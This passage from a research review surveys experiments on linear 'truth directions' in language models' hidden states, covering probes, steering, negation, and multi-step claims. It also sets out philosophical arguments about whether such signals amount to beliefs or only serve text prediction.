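These experiments covered few families of models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for truth directions in fourteen small models from six families, most with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The statements came in pairs that differed in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini read the hidden state at the full stop. Because both sentences end with the same full stop, any difference between the two states had to come from the model's processing of the earlier words. The method subtracts one state from the other in each pair and finds the direction that accounts for most of these differences. It requires pairs in which one sentence is true and the other false, but it uses labels for which is which only in the final step, to decide which end of the direction counts as true.

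On 250 pairs of often obscure facts, the direction's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across the fourteen models, while a full probe scored between 0.64 and 0.90. The signal was generally stronger for common facts and in models that could complete more of the facts correctly by themselves. In one Qwen model, the direction's AUC was 0.79 on these pairs and 0.94 on 45 common facts. Across five Qwen models, it rose from 0.705 in a model that completed 28 percent of the facts correctly to 0.844 in one that completed 40 percent.

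We would expect this if the model were assessing statements, since its assessments should be worse on unfamiliar subjects. We would not expect a superficial cue, such as sentence length, to weaken on those subjects. An association between words might, however, because a model that has rarely read about a fact will associate its words only weakly. Two Gemma models also did not fit the pattern, as the one that completed slightly fewer facts had the clearer direction.

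In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used such a direction to answer multiple-choice questions. They computed the difference-in-means direction from wrong answers to right ones on fifty questions. For each new question, they picked the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method correctly answered 80 percent of a set of school science questions, compared with 48 percent for picking the option whose wording had the highest probability under the model. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because it doesn't include asking the model to choose among the options.

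Subtracting the state for a question with no answer, rather than with a wrong answer, produced a direction that mostly reflected whether an answer was present. With that direction, one Gemma model got 27.6 percent of the science questions right, compared with 66.5 percent with the direction based on wrong answers.

The method has clear limits, since the directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in most of the models. In three small models, the science direction improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, while a direction learned from TruthfulQA itself improved them by 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the TruthfulQA direction as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones, which is not the same as separating true from false.

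They also had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the science direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were correct 35.3 percent of the time, slightly less than the 36.0 percent for the model's single most probable answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7 percent. They attribute the failure to the format of the answers, which were longer and looser than those in the fifty examples. If so, the direction measures correctness only for answers similar in format to the examples.

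The clearest evidence that a model's internal assessment can differ from its answer comes from Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, where they call the assessment the judgment and the answer the verdict. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed only the instruction, for example by asking whether it was incorrect. The AUC of a probe trained with the original question fell from 0.815 to 0.650 with the reworded one.

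The probe might have failed because the model's judgment had changed, or because the hidden state also contains information about how to reply. To distinguish these explanations, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same input under different instructions. They found a few directions, typically eight, that varied with the instruction, and removed them from the probe. The corrected probe scored 0.802 with the reworded question, which they had not used to find those directions.

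They then trained a probe on the models' own verdicts instead of the facts, and looked at cases where a model contradicted itself across the two questions, such as by answering "yes" to both. The corrected probe still predicted the original verdict from the hidden states for the reworded question, with an AUC of 0.953, so the models' judgments had apparently stayed the same even though their verdicts changed.

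The judgment also influenced the model's reply. When the model had to answer yes or no, adding the direction at an intermediate layer multiplied the odds of the reply that meant "correct" by about eleven. When "B" meant correct and "A" incorrect, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.6 per unit, so how strongly the judgment affects the reply depends on the form of the reply.

The model had partly assessed the proposed answer before it was asked whether the answer was correct. A probe had an AUC of 0.741 at the end of the answer and 0.812 after the question. The human readers studied by Richter and colleagues also checked statements when their task didn't require it, but the model improved its assessment when asked, which goes beyond an automatic check.

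### From signal to judgment

The case for judgment rests on these findings together. If a direction learned from comparisons of numbers also separates correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones, it can't depend on anything peculiar to numbers, and truth is the obvious common factor. If researchers can find the direction without labels, the distinction is already prominent in the model's hidden states and not something they imposed. If moving a hidden state along the direction changes the answer, later layers must be responding to that direction. A state that varies with the truth of what the model reads and affects its answers has much of the function that a belief has in a person.

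One direction in LLaMA-2-70B came close to showing all of this. Marks and Tegmark found it with the label-free method, using only statements that compare numbers. It classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish statements correctly. Intervening along it shifted the model's treatment of true statements fully to false (1.02) and its treatment of false ones 0.57 of the way to true. This result is hard to explain unless the model represents something very close to truth and uses it.

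The result could still reflect a feature that closely tracks truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because the statements were simple and uncontroversial. Label-free methods have a similar weakness, since they can detect any feature that consistently takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, including the opinion of a character in the text.

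### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein judge whether such a signal counts as a belief by four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

The accuracy criterion applies only to subjects on which we would expect the model to be right. The task has been compared to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy. Researchers therefore can't test accuracy on contested claims such as "humans have free will", where a model's opinion would be most interesting.

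Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, instead of whether they are true. They decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain a system's success better than merely reasonable ones do. On this point their approach differs from Habermas's, which requires a judgment to rest on reasons.

A coherent signal gives opposite readings for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

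Researchers look for uniformity across subjects partly for their own convenience. A model that tracked truth through separate mechanisms for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its view on a new subject. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The single direction in LLaMA-2-70B supports it, while the nearly perpendicular directions that Armstrong and colleagues found count against it. When Vicidomini mixed two very different sets of statements, the AUC of a single direction fell to 0.64, but a full probe still reached 0.84. Much of the information about truth therefore lay outside that direction.

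The use requirement is that the model relies on the signal as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model switched its advice from the umbrella to the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using that belief. The test is generally harder than this, because the effect that would count as use depends on what the system is trying to do. For example, an honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from knowing the truth, but they would say different things.

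A signal can meet the standard of accuracy but largely fail that of use. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the direction learned without labels from comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish statements as accurately as other directions did. But in the intervention it moved false statements only 0.08 of the way to true, and true ones 0.17 of the way to false.

Marks and Tegmark also found a direction with the opposite problem. They trained a probe on text that made no factual claims, labelled by whether the final word was likely or unlikely. Its direction moved the model's answers 0.70 and 0.54 of the way, although the probe did worse than chance on statements where the true ones tend to be improbable. The direction may have worked on the Spanish statements because the true ones are nearly always more probable. A signal can therefore influence a model's answers without being a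 belief about what is true.

A signal in a model can count as a belief to a greater or lesser degree. It might be right about most familiar facts, coherent for simple sentences but not for complicated ones, and influential in some tasks but not others. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that belief is a matter of degree because they want to attribute beliefs to models where doing so helps to explain and predict what the models do, and some attributions help more than others.

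The degree to which a state counts as a belief is different from the model's confidence. A model might be 60 percent confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the state representing that confidence might meet the four standards well or badly. A high probe score could reflect strong confidence in a claim without the underlying state being any more of a belief.

### Believing, supposing and wanting

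The standard of use is meant to ensure that a signal plays the role of a belief, but existing experiments mostly show that altering the signal changes the model's answer. Chalmers distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system has towards it. The altered state could be a supposition or a desire rather than a belief, since those attitudes can also change an answer.

Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that a person holds even while asleep from judgments active at a particular moment. In a neural network, the lasting beliefs would be in the parameters and the active judgments in the hidden states. Probes read hidden states, so at best they detect a judgment that the model makes while processing a text. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement in other conversations to learn whether the model makes the same judgment there.

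Wanting is fairly easy to tell apart from believing. A thermostat, one of Chalmers's examples, can represent that the room is at 60 degrees while its target is 70. If someone opens a window, the state that represents the current temperature should change, while the one that represents the target should stay the same and turn on the heating. Similarly, a model that believes an earthquake has happened might offer advice on finding shelter, while a model that wanted an earthquake would try to cause one.

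Supposing is harder to distinguish from believing because both support the same reasoning. If someone tells a model to suppose that the capital of France is Rome, and then asks where a French president would probably live, "Rome" is a sensible answer. A model that believed the capital was Rome would give the same answer. So if a steering experiment changes a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", it may have changed what the model believes, or only what the model supposes while answering.

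Researchers could separate them by measuring the truth signal for "The capital of France is Rome" before, during and after the exercise. If the signal stays low throughout, even while the model answers "Rome", it behaves like a belief, and some other state must represent the supposition. If it rises during the exercise and falls afterwards, it tracks whatever the model is currently assuming.

Evidence should also affect belief and supposition differently. A person who believes that it is raining will change her mind on seeing a dry street and a clear sky, while someone who is only supposing it can keep doing so. Researchers could ask a model to assume something about an unfamiliar town and then give it strong evidence that the assumption is false. A signal for belief should fall, even as the model continues to reason correctly from the assumption.

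The most demanding test would have the model make a decision without being asked to suppose anything. For example, researchers could steer a model's hidden states towards treating Rome as the capital of France while it books a trip for a visitor who wants to see the French parliament. If the model books a train to Rome, looks for a hotel there and warns the visitor about Italian rail strikes, the altered state is functioning as a belief. If it books a train to Paris but answers "true" when asked whether Rome is the capital of France, the researchers have probably changed only how it answers questions about truth.

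## The view that these signals only help to predict text

A sceptic can accept that probes read truth from a model's hidden states, and that moving a state along the truth direction changes the model's answer, but still deny that the model judges anything. On this view, training rewarded the model for predicting text, and if a truth signal improved the predictions, that fully explains why the model has one. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) quotes a well-known version of this view from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model "is not in the business of making judgements" and only models which words are likely to follow which.

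But it isn't obvious why predicting text would produce a signal for truth. Much of what people write is false, and a model continuing a conspiracy theorist's blog should predict more conspiracy theories, whether or not they are true.

### Why a predictor would separate true from false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Detecting falsehood can therefore help a model predict the next word, even if that is all it has to do. For example, if a document says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can raise the probability that the document will go on to say that the earth is flat.

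The evidence comes from 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened. Of the events marked as certain either way, about 2.09 percent were "certain-false", meaning that they certainly did not happen. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be certain-false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

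This support is weaker than it seems. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the collection for *MAVEN*, say they are Wikipedia articles. More importantly, the labels don't mark false statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who added the labels for *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to rely on the text alone and ignore what they knew about the world. In "The army did not attack", the attack is labelled certain-false because the text presents it as not having happened, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that reports of things that didn't happen cluster together. It is still plausible that falsehoods cluster too, since some authors are careless or dishonest, but these articles don't establish it.

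### What the signal saves

To test whether such clustering could produce a truth signal, Ravfogel and colleagues built a simplified setting in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. A hidden variable determines whether the sequence is true, with both attributes correct, or false, with both drawn at random from all the attributes. The network never sees this variable, but it can infer it by checking whether the first attribute is correct for its subject, which helps it predict the second attribute.

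We can calculate how much it helps. When a network gives probability p to the outcome that occurs, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p is 1 and one bit if p is 1/2. Suppose there are 1,024 attributes and 80 percent of sequences are true. A network that can distinguish true sequences from false ones has zero loss on the true ones, because it can put all its probability on the correct attribute. On the false ones it can only spread its probability evenly over the 1,024 attributes, so its loss is 10 bits. Its average loss is 0.2 × 10, or 2 bits.

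A network that doesn't know has to hedge. Its best policy is to put about 0.8 on the correct attribute and spread the rest over the others. It then pays about 0.32 bits on true sequences and 12.3 on false ones, an average of 2.72. Knowing the hidden variable thus saves about 0.72 bits per prediction. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of the share of true sequences, ρ:

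saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

| Share of true sequences | Saving in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | about 0.72 |
| 0.99 | about 0.08 |

The saving is largest when true and false sequences are equally common, because the hidden variable is then hardest to guess. When 99% of sequences are true, the average saving is small, and most of it comes from the rare false sequences, on each of which the hedging network has about 6.6 extra bits of loss.

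In this world, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows the subject in the training data.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single layer, and its attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far. The hidden state has one coordinate for each token and another for each possible prediction. After training, a subject token adds the prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts its own coordinate. An attribute token adds the coordinate of the subject it belongs to and subtracts the prediction of itself.

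| Token | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| France | + [predict Paris] − [France] |
| Paris | + [France] − [predict Paris] |
| Rome | + [Italy] − [predict Rome] |

The contributions cancel exactly after "France, Paris", at least if all the weights are equal, but after "France, Rome" nothing cancels and four terms remain. The hidden state vector is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one.

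Suppose all the weights are 1. The state at the attribute also contains one coordinate for the current token and one for its position, each equal to 1. After a true pair, no other terms remain, so the vector's length is √2, or about 1.41. After a false pair, four other terms remain, each halved by averaging over two tokens, so the length is √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3, or about 1.73.

A linear probe can't measure length directly, but standard language models rescale their hidden states to a fixed length at every layer, a step called normalisation. In this network, normalisation divides each vector by its length. The position coordinate, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 0.71 after the true pair and 0.58 after the false one. A linear probe can then separate true from false by applying a threshold of 0.65 to this coordinate.

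Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Before that step, the hidden state is the sum of one term that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so any linear score is also such a sum. The scores of "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" must add up to the same total as those of "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because the same four words contribute to both totals, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

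The rescaling also changes the prediction. When the network reaches the next subject, "Churchill", the leftovers from "France, Rome" are still in the average. They make the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the component that favours "British", and the prediction becomes less confident. How well the earlier text matches what the network has memorised therefore affects how strongly memorised facts influence the next prediction.

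### From the miniature world to trained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer network on data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 percent true sequences. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false sequences, where that prediction was almost always wrong. Probes could not separate true from false sequences until about batch 7,500, after roughly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. Around the same time, the probability the network gave to the correct attribute in false sequences fell.

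This order makes sense, since a network can't detect a mismatch with a fact it hasn't learned. The long delay also fits how little the signal improves prediction. The signal appeared even later when a larger share of the sequences were true, and it never appeared when all of them were true and it could not have improved prediction. But in the simpler network with fixed attention, it appeared even when all the sequences were true, as a by-product of how the network learned the facts. A truth signal can therefore arise without having been useful for prediction, which slightly complicates the sceptic's account.

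The same two phases occurred in small networks of two to nine layers trained on ordinary sentences. The researchers had paired the sentences so that both in a pair were true or both were false, which again built the clustering into the data. Tests on models trained on natural text were more informative.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-3-8B assigns to the correct last word in sentences about which language someone speaks. This probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference-in-means direction, from false to true, at one layer tended to raise it again, even after false sentences. So Llama predicts more errors after errors, as expected if falsehoods cluster in its training text, and the truth direction contributes to this.

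They also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The probe's task was to classify the preceding statements as true or false. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the next word after false statements than after true ones, measured as a difference in entropy.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty |
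|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The phases overlap here, with the truth signal growing while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because natural text keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise, probably not the only one. The Llama and Pythia results support the general idea that truth is useful for prediction, but how large models compute the signal remains unknown.

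### Predicting the author

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had earlier put the same idea in terms of authors. They suggest that sources that are usually right share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to recognise this kind of author, which they call a truthful persona. The model then infers from the text so far whether such an author is writing, and continues accordingly.

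If these signals only help to predict text, a probe should be able to detect something about an answer's truthfulness before the model has written it. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and trained probes on the model's hidden states for the question alone. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 65 percent. This is only moderately better than guessing, but the probes can't have been detecting the truth of an answer that didn't exist yet. They may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

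Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10 percent, and training on ordinary trivia lowered it to 24, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. They conclude that the training switched the model to a truthful persona it already had. They acknowledge, though, that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, though untruthful training still lowered it to 31.

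Their clearest result comes from small networks trained on arithmetic attributed to invented authors. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one set of data, some authors were truthful about nearly every operation and others about almost none. The network then predicted that an author would be similarly truthful or untruthful on an operation it had never seen that author use. In another set, the authors it had seen use every operation were each truthful about different operations. The network no longer generalised in this way, and it predicted that even the most truthful of the new authors would get the unfamiliar operation wrong.

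In the network trained on consistent authors, probes could recover both the true and the false answer before the network produced either, whichever kind of author was writing. The network had apparently computed both answers and then produced the one that fit the author.

These two accounts differ in whether the model has to assess claims. If it recognises truthful authors by their style, it doesn't have to, and it will treat a falsehood in polished prose as true. The miniature world of Ravfogel and colleagues has no stylistic clues, so their network has to check what it reads against what it has memorised. Real text contains both kinds of clue, and a model that learns which sources are reliable could use either.

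### Prediction rewards consistency

Both accounts give truth an advantage over falsehood that it may not always have. In the work of Ravfogel and colleagues, the false attributes are random, so the truth is the only pattern to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when falsehoods also follow a pattern. The networks learned from mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability the networks gave the correct solution with the total probability they gave all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half of the combined probability.

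When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred correct solutions 59 percent of the time. Smaller networks showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, networks of every size preferred correct solutions between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the time. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below 50 percent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. The networks favored correct solutions over those that followed this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

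These experiments measured the networks' outputs, not their hidden states, and the networks were tiny by current standards. But they suggest that prediction by itself favours whatever is consistent and learnable, which excludes random mistakes but arguably includes a false system such as astrology. If a truth signal exists only because it helps prediction, it might respond to agreement with the dominant pattern in the training text. That pattern is usually correct about capital cities but less reliably correct about diets.

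### What a predictor's states answer to

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) examines a philosophical argument that would make this a difference of kind. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant when I am not, nothing has gone wrong. If I believe it, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen.

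Developers adjust a language model so that its probabilities match the text it learns from, and its internal states are supposed to contribute to this. On this view, a state succeeds if it leads to the right probabilities, whether or not it represents the world correctly. The model may still contain a detailed and largely accurate representation of the world, but a simpler, inaccurate one would be better for it to have if it predicted the text better. Proponents conclude that accuracy is at most a means of predicting text, and that these states are therefore not beliefs.

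Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models trained only to predict ordinary text, but not for all language models. Developers of assistants also train them with human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the further function of being true, and can become beliefs. A camera could have the same effect if it made the model's states respond to what is in front of the camera. Training on text that somebody had selected for its truth could also have this effect, but text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

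They doubt their own answer because raters reward what those raters believe, which may be false, and a camera records only how things look. But people also learn from fallible teachers and eyes, so these doubts, taken far enough, would also cast doubt on human beliefs.

This answer has the odd consequence that a signal could become a belief without itself changing. Pythia developed its truth signal while learning to predict text, so on this view the signal was not a belief. Suppose its developers now trained Pythia to be truthful, and the training left the signal as it was but made the answers depend on it more. Joshi and colleagues think roughly this happens, since they suggest that such training only changes which answer a model picks. The same direction would then become a belief because its function had changed. This may be acceptable, since a stone can become a doorstop without changing,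 but it means that no probe or other examination of the signal alone could settle whether it is a belief.

### The word "only"

The simplest sceptical argument is that training produced the signal because it improved predictions, so the signal represents only which text is probable.

The comparison with evolution shows why this view fails. Believing that a lion was behind the bush helped people survive because the belief was about the lion, not about how many grandchildren they would have. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* makes a similar argument in reply to Shanahan.

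In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein concede that learning to predict text puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. But one family of philosophical theories holds that a state represents something partly because a selection process shaped it to carry information about that thing, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires in the full sense, because this also requires stable dispositions to act.

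This reply does not defeat Hofweber and colleagues' argument, because they grant that the states represent the world and are concerned only with what makes a state wrong. But the comparison with people also raises a problem for their argument. If the process that produced a state sets the standard for judging it, then human beliefs should be judged by whether they help people survive and reproduce. A patient's unfounded optimism would meet that standard if it helped her recover, but we say that she is mistaken.

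Perhaps truth is the standard for human beliefs because beliefs usually help people by being true. In that case, a model's signal could have the same standard if it improves predictions by being right about the world. Or perhaps truth is the standard because people hold one another to it, which is close to Habermas's view. A model could then acquire the standard if people held it to the truth, and feedback from raters would be a rather crude first step.

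The miniature world shows what would follow from the first of these explanations. Suppose that 70 percent of the sentences about some general give the same wrong birthplace. The network would memorise it, treat the correct birthplace as a mismatch, and predict the text better as a result. Someone who had read only those sentences would also believe the wrong birthplace. But if she found the general's birth certificate, she would have a reason to change her mind, however many sentences gave the wrong birthplace. The network has no equivalent of the certificate because it can only count more sentences.

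### What would rule out a stance

The fact that a signal helps to predict text therefore doesn't rule out that the model also takes a stance on whether the text is true or sound. Ruling that out requires a further claim about what the model can't do.

A sceptic could claim that models only look things up. The one-layer network only compares "France, Rome" with a stored pair. It can't judge a claim by weighing reasons, because its four-token texts don't contain any. Its check resembles the involuntary one that Richter and colleagues found in human readers. But most text is not like this. The last chapter of a detective story is easier to predict for a reader who has worked out which suspect the evidence points to, so training a model to predict text may favour weighing reasons as well as remembering facts. The sceptic would have to show that a model's truth signal doesn't change when a text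 gives good reasons for it to change, or that it changes just as much for bad reasons.

The sceptic could also claim that the signal is only about the document, not the world. Suppose a historian reads in a propaganda leaflet that a battle was won, when she knows it was lost. She judges the claim false and expects the next one to be false too. When she puts the leaflet down, she no longer has that expectation, but she still judges the claim false. In the one-layer network, the mismatch is like her judgement, and the drop in confidence is like her expectation. To rule out a stance in larger models, the sceptic needs evidence that they have only the expectation, such as a signal that follows whatever the current document presents as true.

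A language model does everything, including booking a train or correcting a user, through the probabilities it gives to tokens, much as a person acts through her muscles. Showing that the signal affects only the next token therefore doesn't show that it only helps to predict text. The relevant question is whether the signal guides the model when it advises or acts, as well as when it continues somebody else's text.

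A sceptic might avoid all this by adopting Habermas's stricter requirement of answerability, which present models presumably don't meet. But that objection would have nothing to do with prediction, and would apply equally to a machine that had learned in an entirely different way.

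## Whether the signal tracks truth or something that usually goes with it

A truth probe may score well by detecting a cue that usually accompanies truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it also makes a claim found in many texts, uses probable wording, and matches the answer the model would give if asked. Each of these cues diverges from truth in a different kind of text.

| What the probe might detect | Material that separates it from truth |
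|---|---|
| How often the training text repeats the claim | Popular misconceptions |
| How probable the wording is | Truths in improbable wording |
| Affirmative or negative form | "The city of Paris is not in France" |
| The answer the model would give | Tasks that call for a false answer |

### Negation

Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements scores "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is in Australia" low. Given "Paris is not in Australia", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, such probes often score the false one higher. Vicidomini found that a direction learned from affirmative statements in a small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

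In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such reversals with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account then comes down to this:

hidden state = average + t × general direction + t × p × polarity direction

In a toy model with an average of zero, the general direction is (1, 0) and the polarity direction is (0, 2). The difference in means for affirmative statements then points along (1, 2), so the probe adds the first coordinate to twice the second.

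| Statement | t | p | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong, although the first number alone is enough to classify all four correctly. The second number is positive whenever "Paris" and "France" occur together, with or without "not". A signal for words that belong together would behave the same way, and a sceptic would expect text prediction to produce such a signal.

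Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the hidden states and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. Consistent with this pattern, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in the middle layers. The model apparently represents whether the words belong together before it takes the "not" into account.

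This helps reconcile other results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently. But they read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a deeper layer might have given a better result.

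In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on the negated statements, and these did as well as probes for the originals. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether negated statements were true, even if a probe trained only on affirmative statements would have missed it.

### When one direction is not enough

Bao and colleagues also joined statements with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements did better than chance on both kinds of compound, though on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". This doesn't show that the model understood the two words, because a signal that only counted the true halves would do well too. An "and" sentence is true only when the count is 2, and an "or" sentence is false only when it is 0. Since Bao and colleagues scored the two kinds separately, such a signal would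 have ranked every true sentence above every false one within each kind.

The same probes worked on questions with proposed answers, and on the academic test MMLU they generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. In a practical trial, Llama-3.1-8B wrote twenty answers to each question in a trivia set, and 55.29 percent of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26 percent of all the answers, and 64.06 percent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that only about 20 percent of the rejected answers were correct, but also that the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. A probe that detected probability might have produced similar results, since a model's more probable answers are more often correct.

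Vicidomini's single direction had a much lower AUC than a full probe on a mixture of very different statements, but in the Qwen model the gap was only 0.05 on common facts and 0.06 on obscure ones. A single direction therefore works least well when it has to cover several kinds of statement at once.

Vicidomini then computed a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of which kinds had similar directions was largely the same across fourteen models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. Each model seems to have a family of related truth directions.

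### Claims the model has to work out

Recalling that Paris is in France takes one step. To test whether the signal is still present for claims that require more steps, Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements of increasing difficulty.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
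| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| One, two or three operations | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes were trained at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for the first three tasks and for the two-city counts, where it is enough to check each city, were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on. The signal for arithmetic appeared in much later layers.

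Probes did much worse when the model had to keep track of an intermediate result. Those trained and tested on five-city counts reached an AUC of only about 0.82, and most of the drop had already appeared with three cities. A probe trained on two-city counts scored 0.57 on five-city counts, close to guessing. In arithmetic, probes did well with one operation and much worse with two, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

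Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the truth direction with the question was almost at right angles to the direction without it. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. The question also made the directions generalize better. At layer 25, it raised the average AUC of a probe trained on single-operation sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on the first three factual tasks. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. Neither an instruction just to read the sentence nor a string of unrelated words had this effect. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts.

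Word frequency seems unlikely to explain why a probe trained on statements about sums also works on statements about cities. The effect of the question also suggests that the model does something more when asked for an assessment, as Jang and colleagues found with proposed answers.

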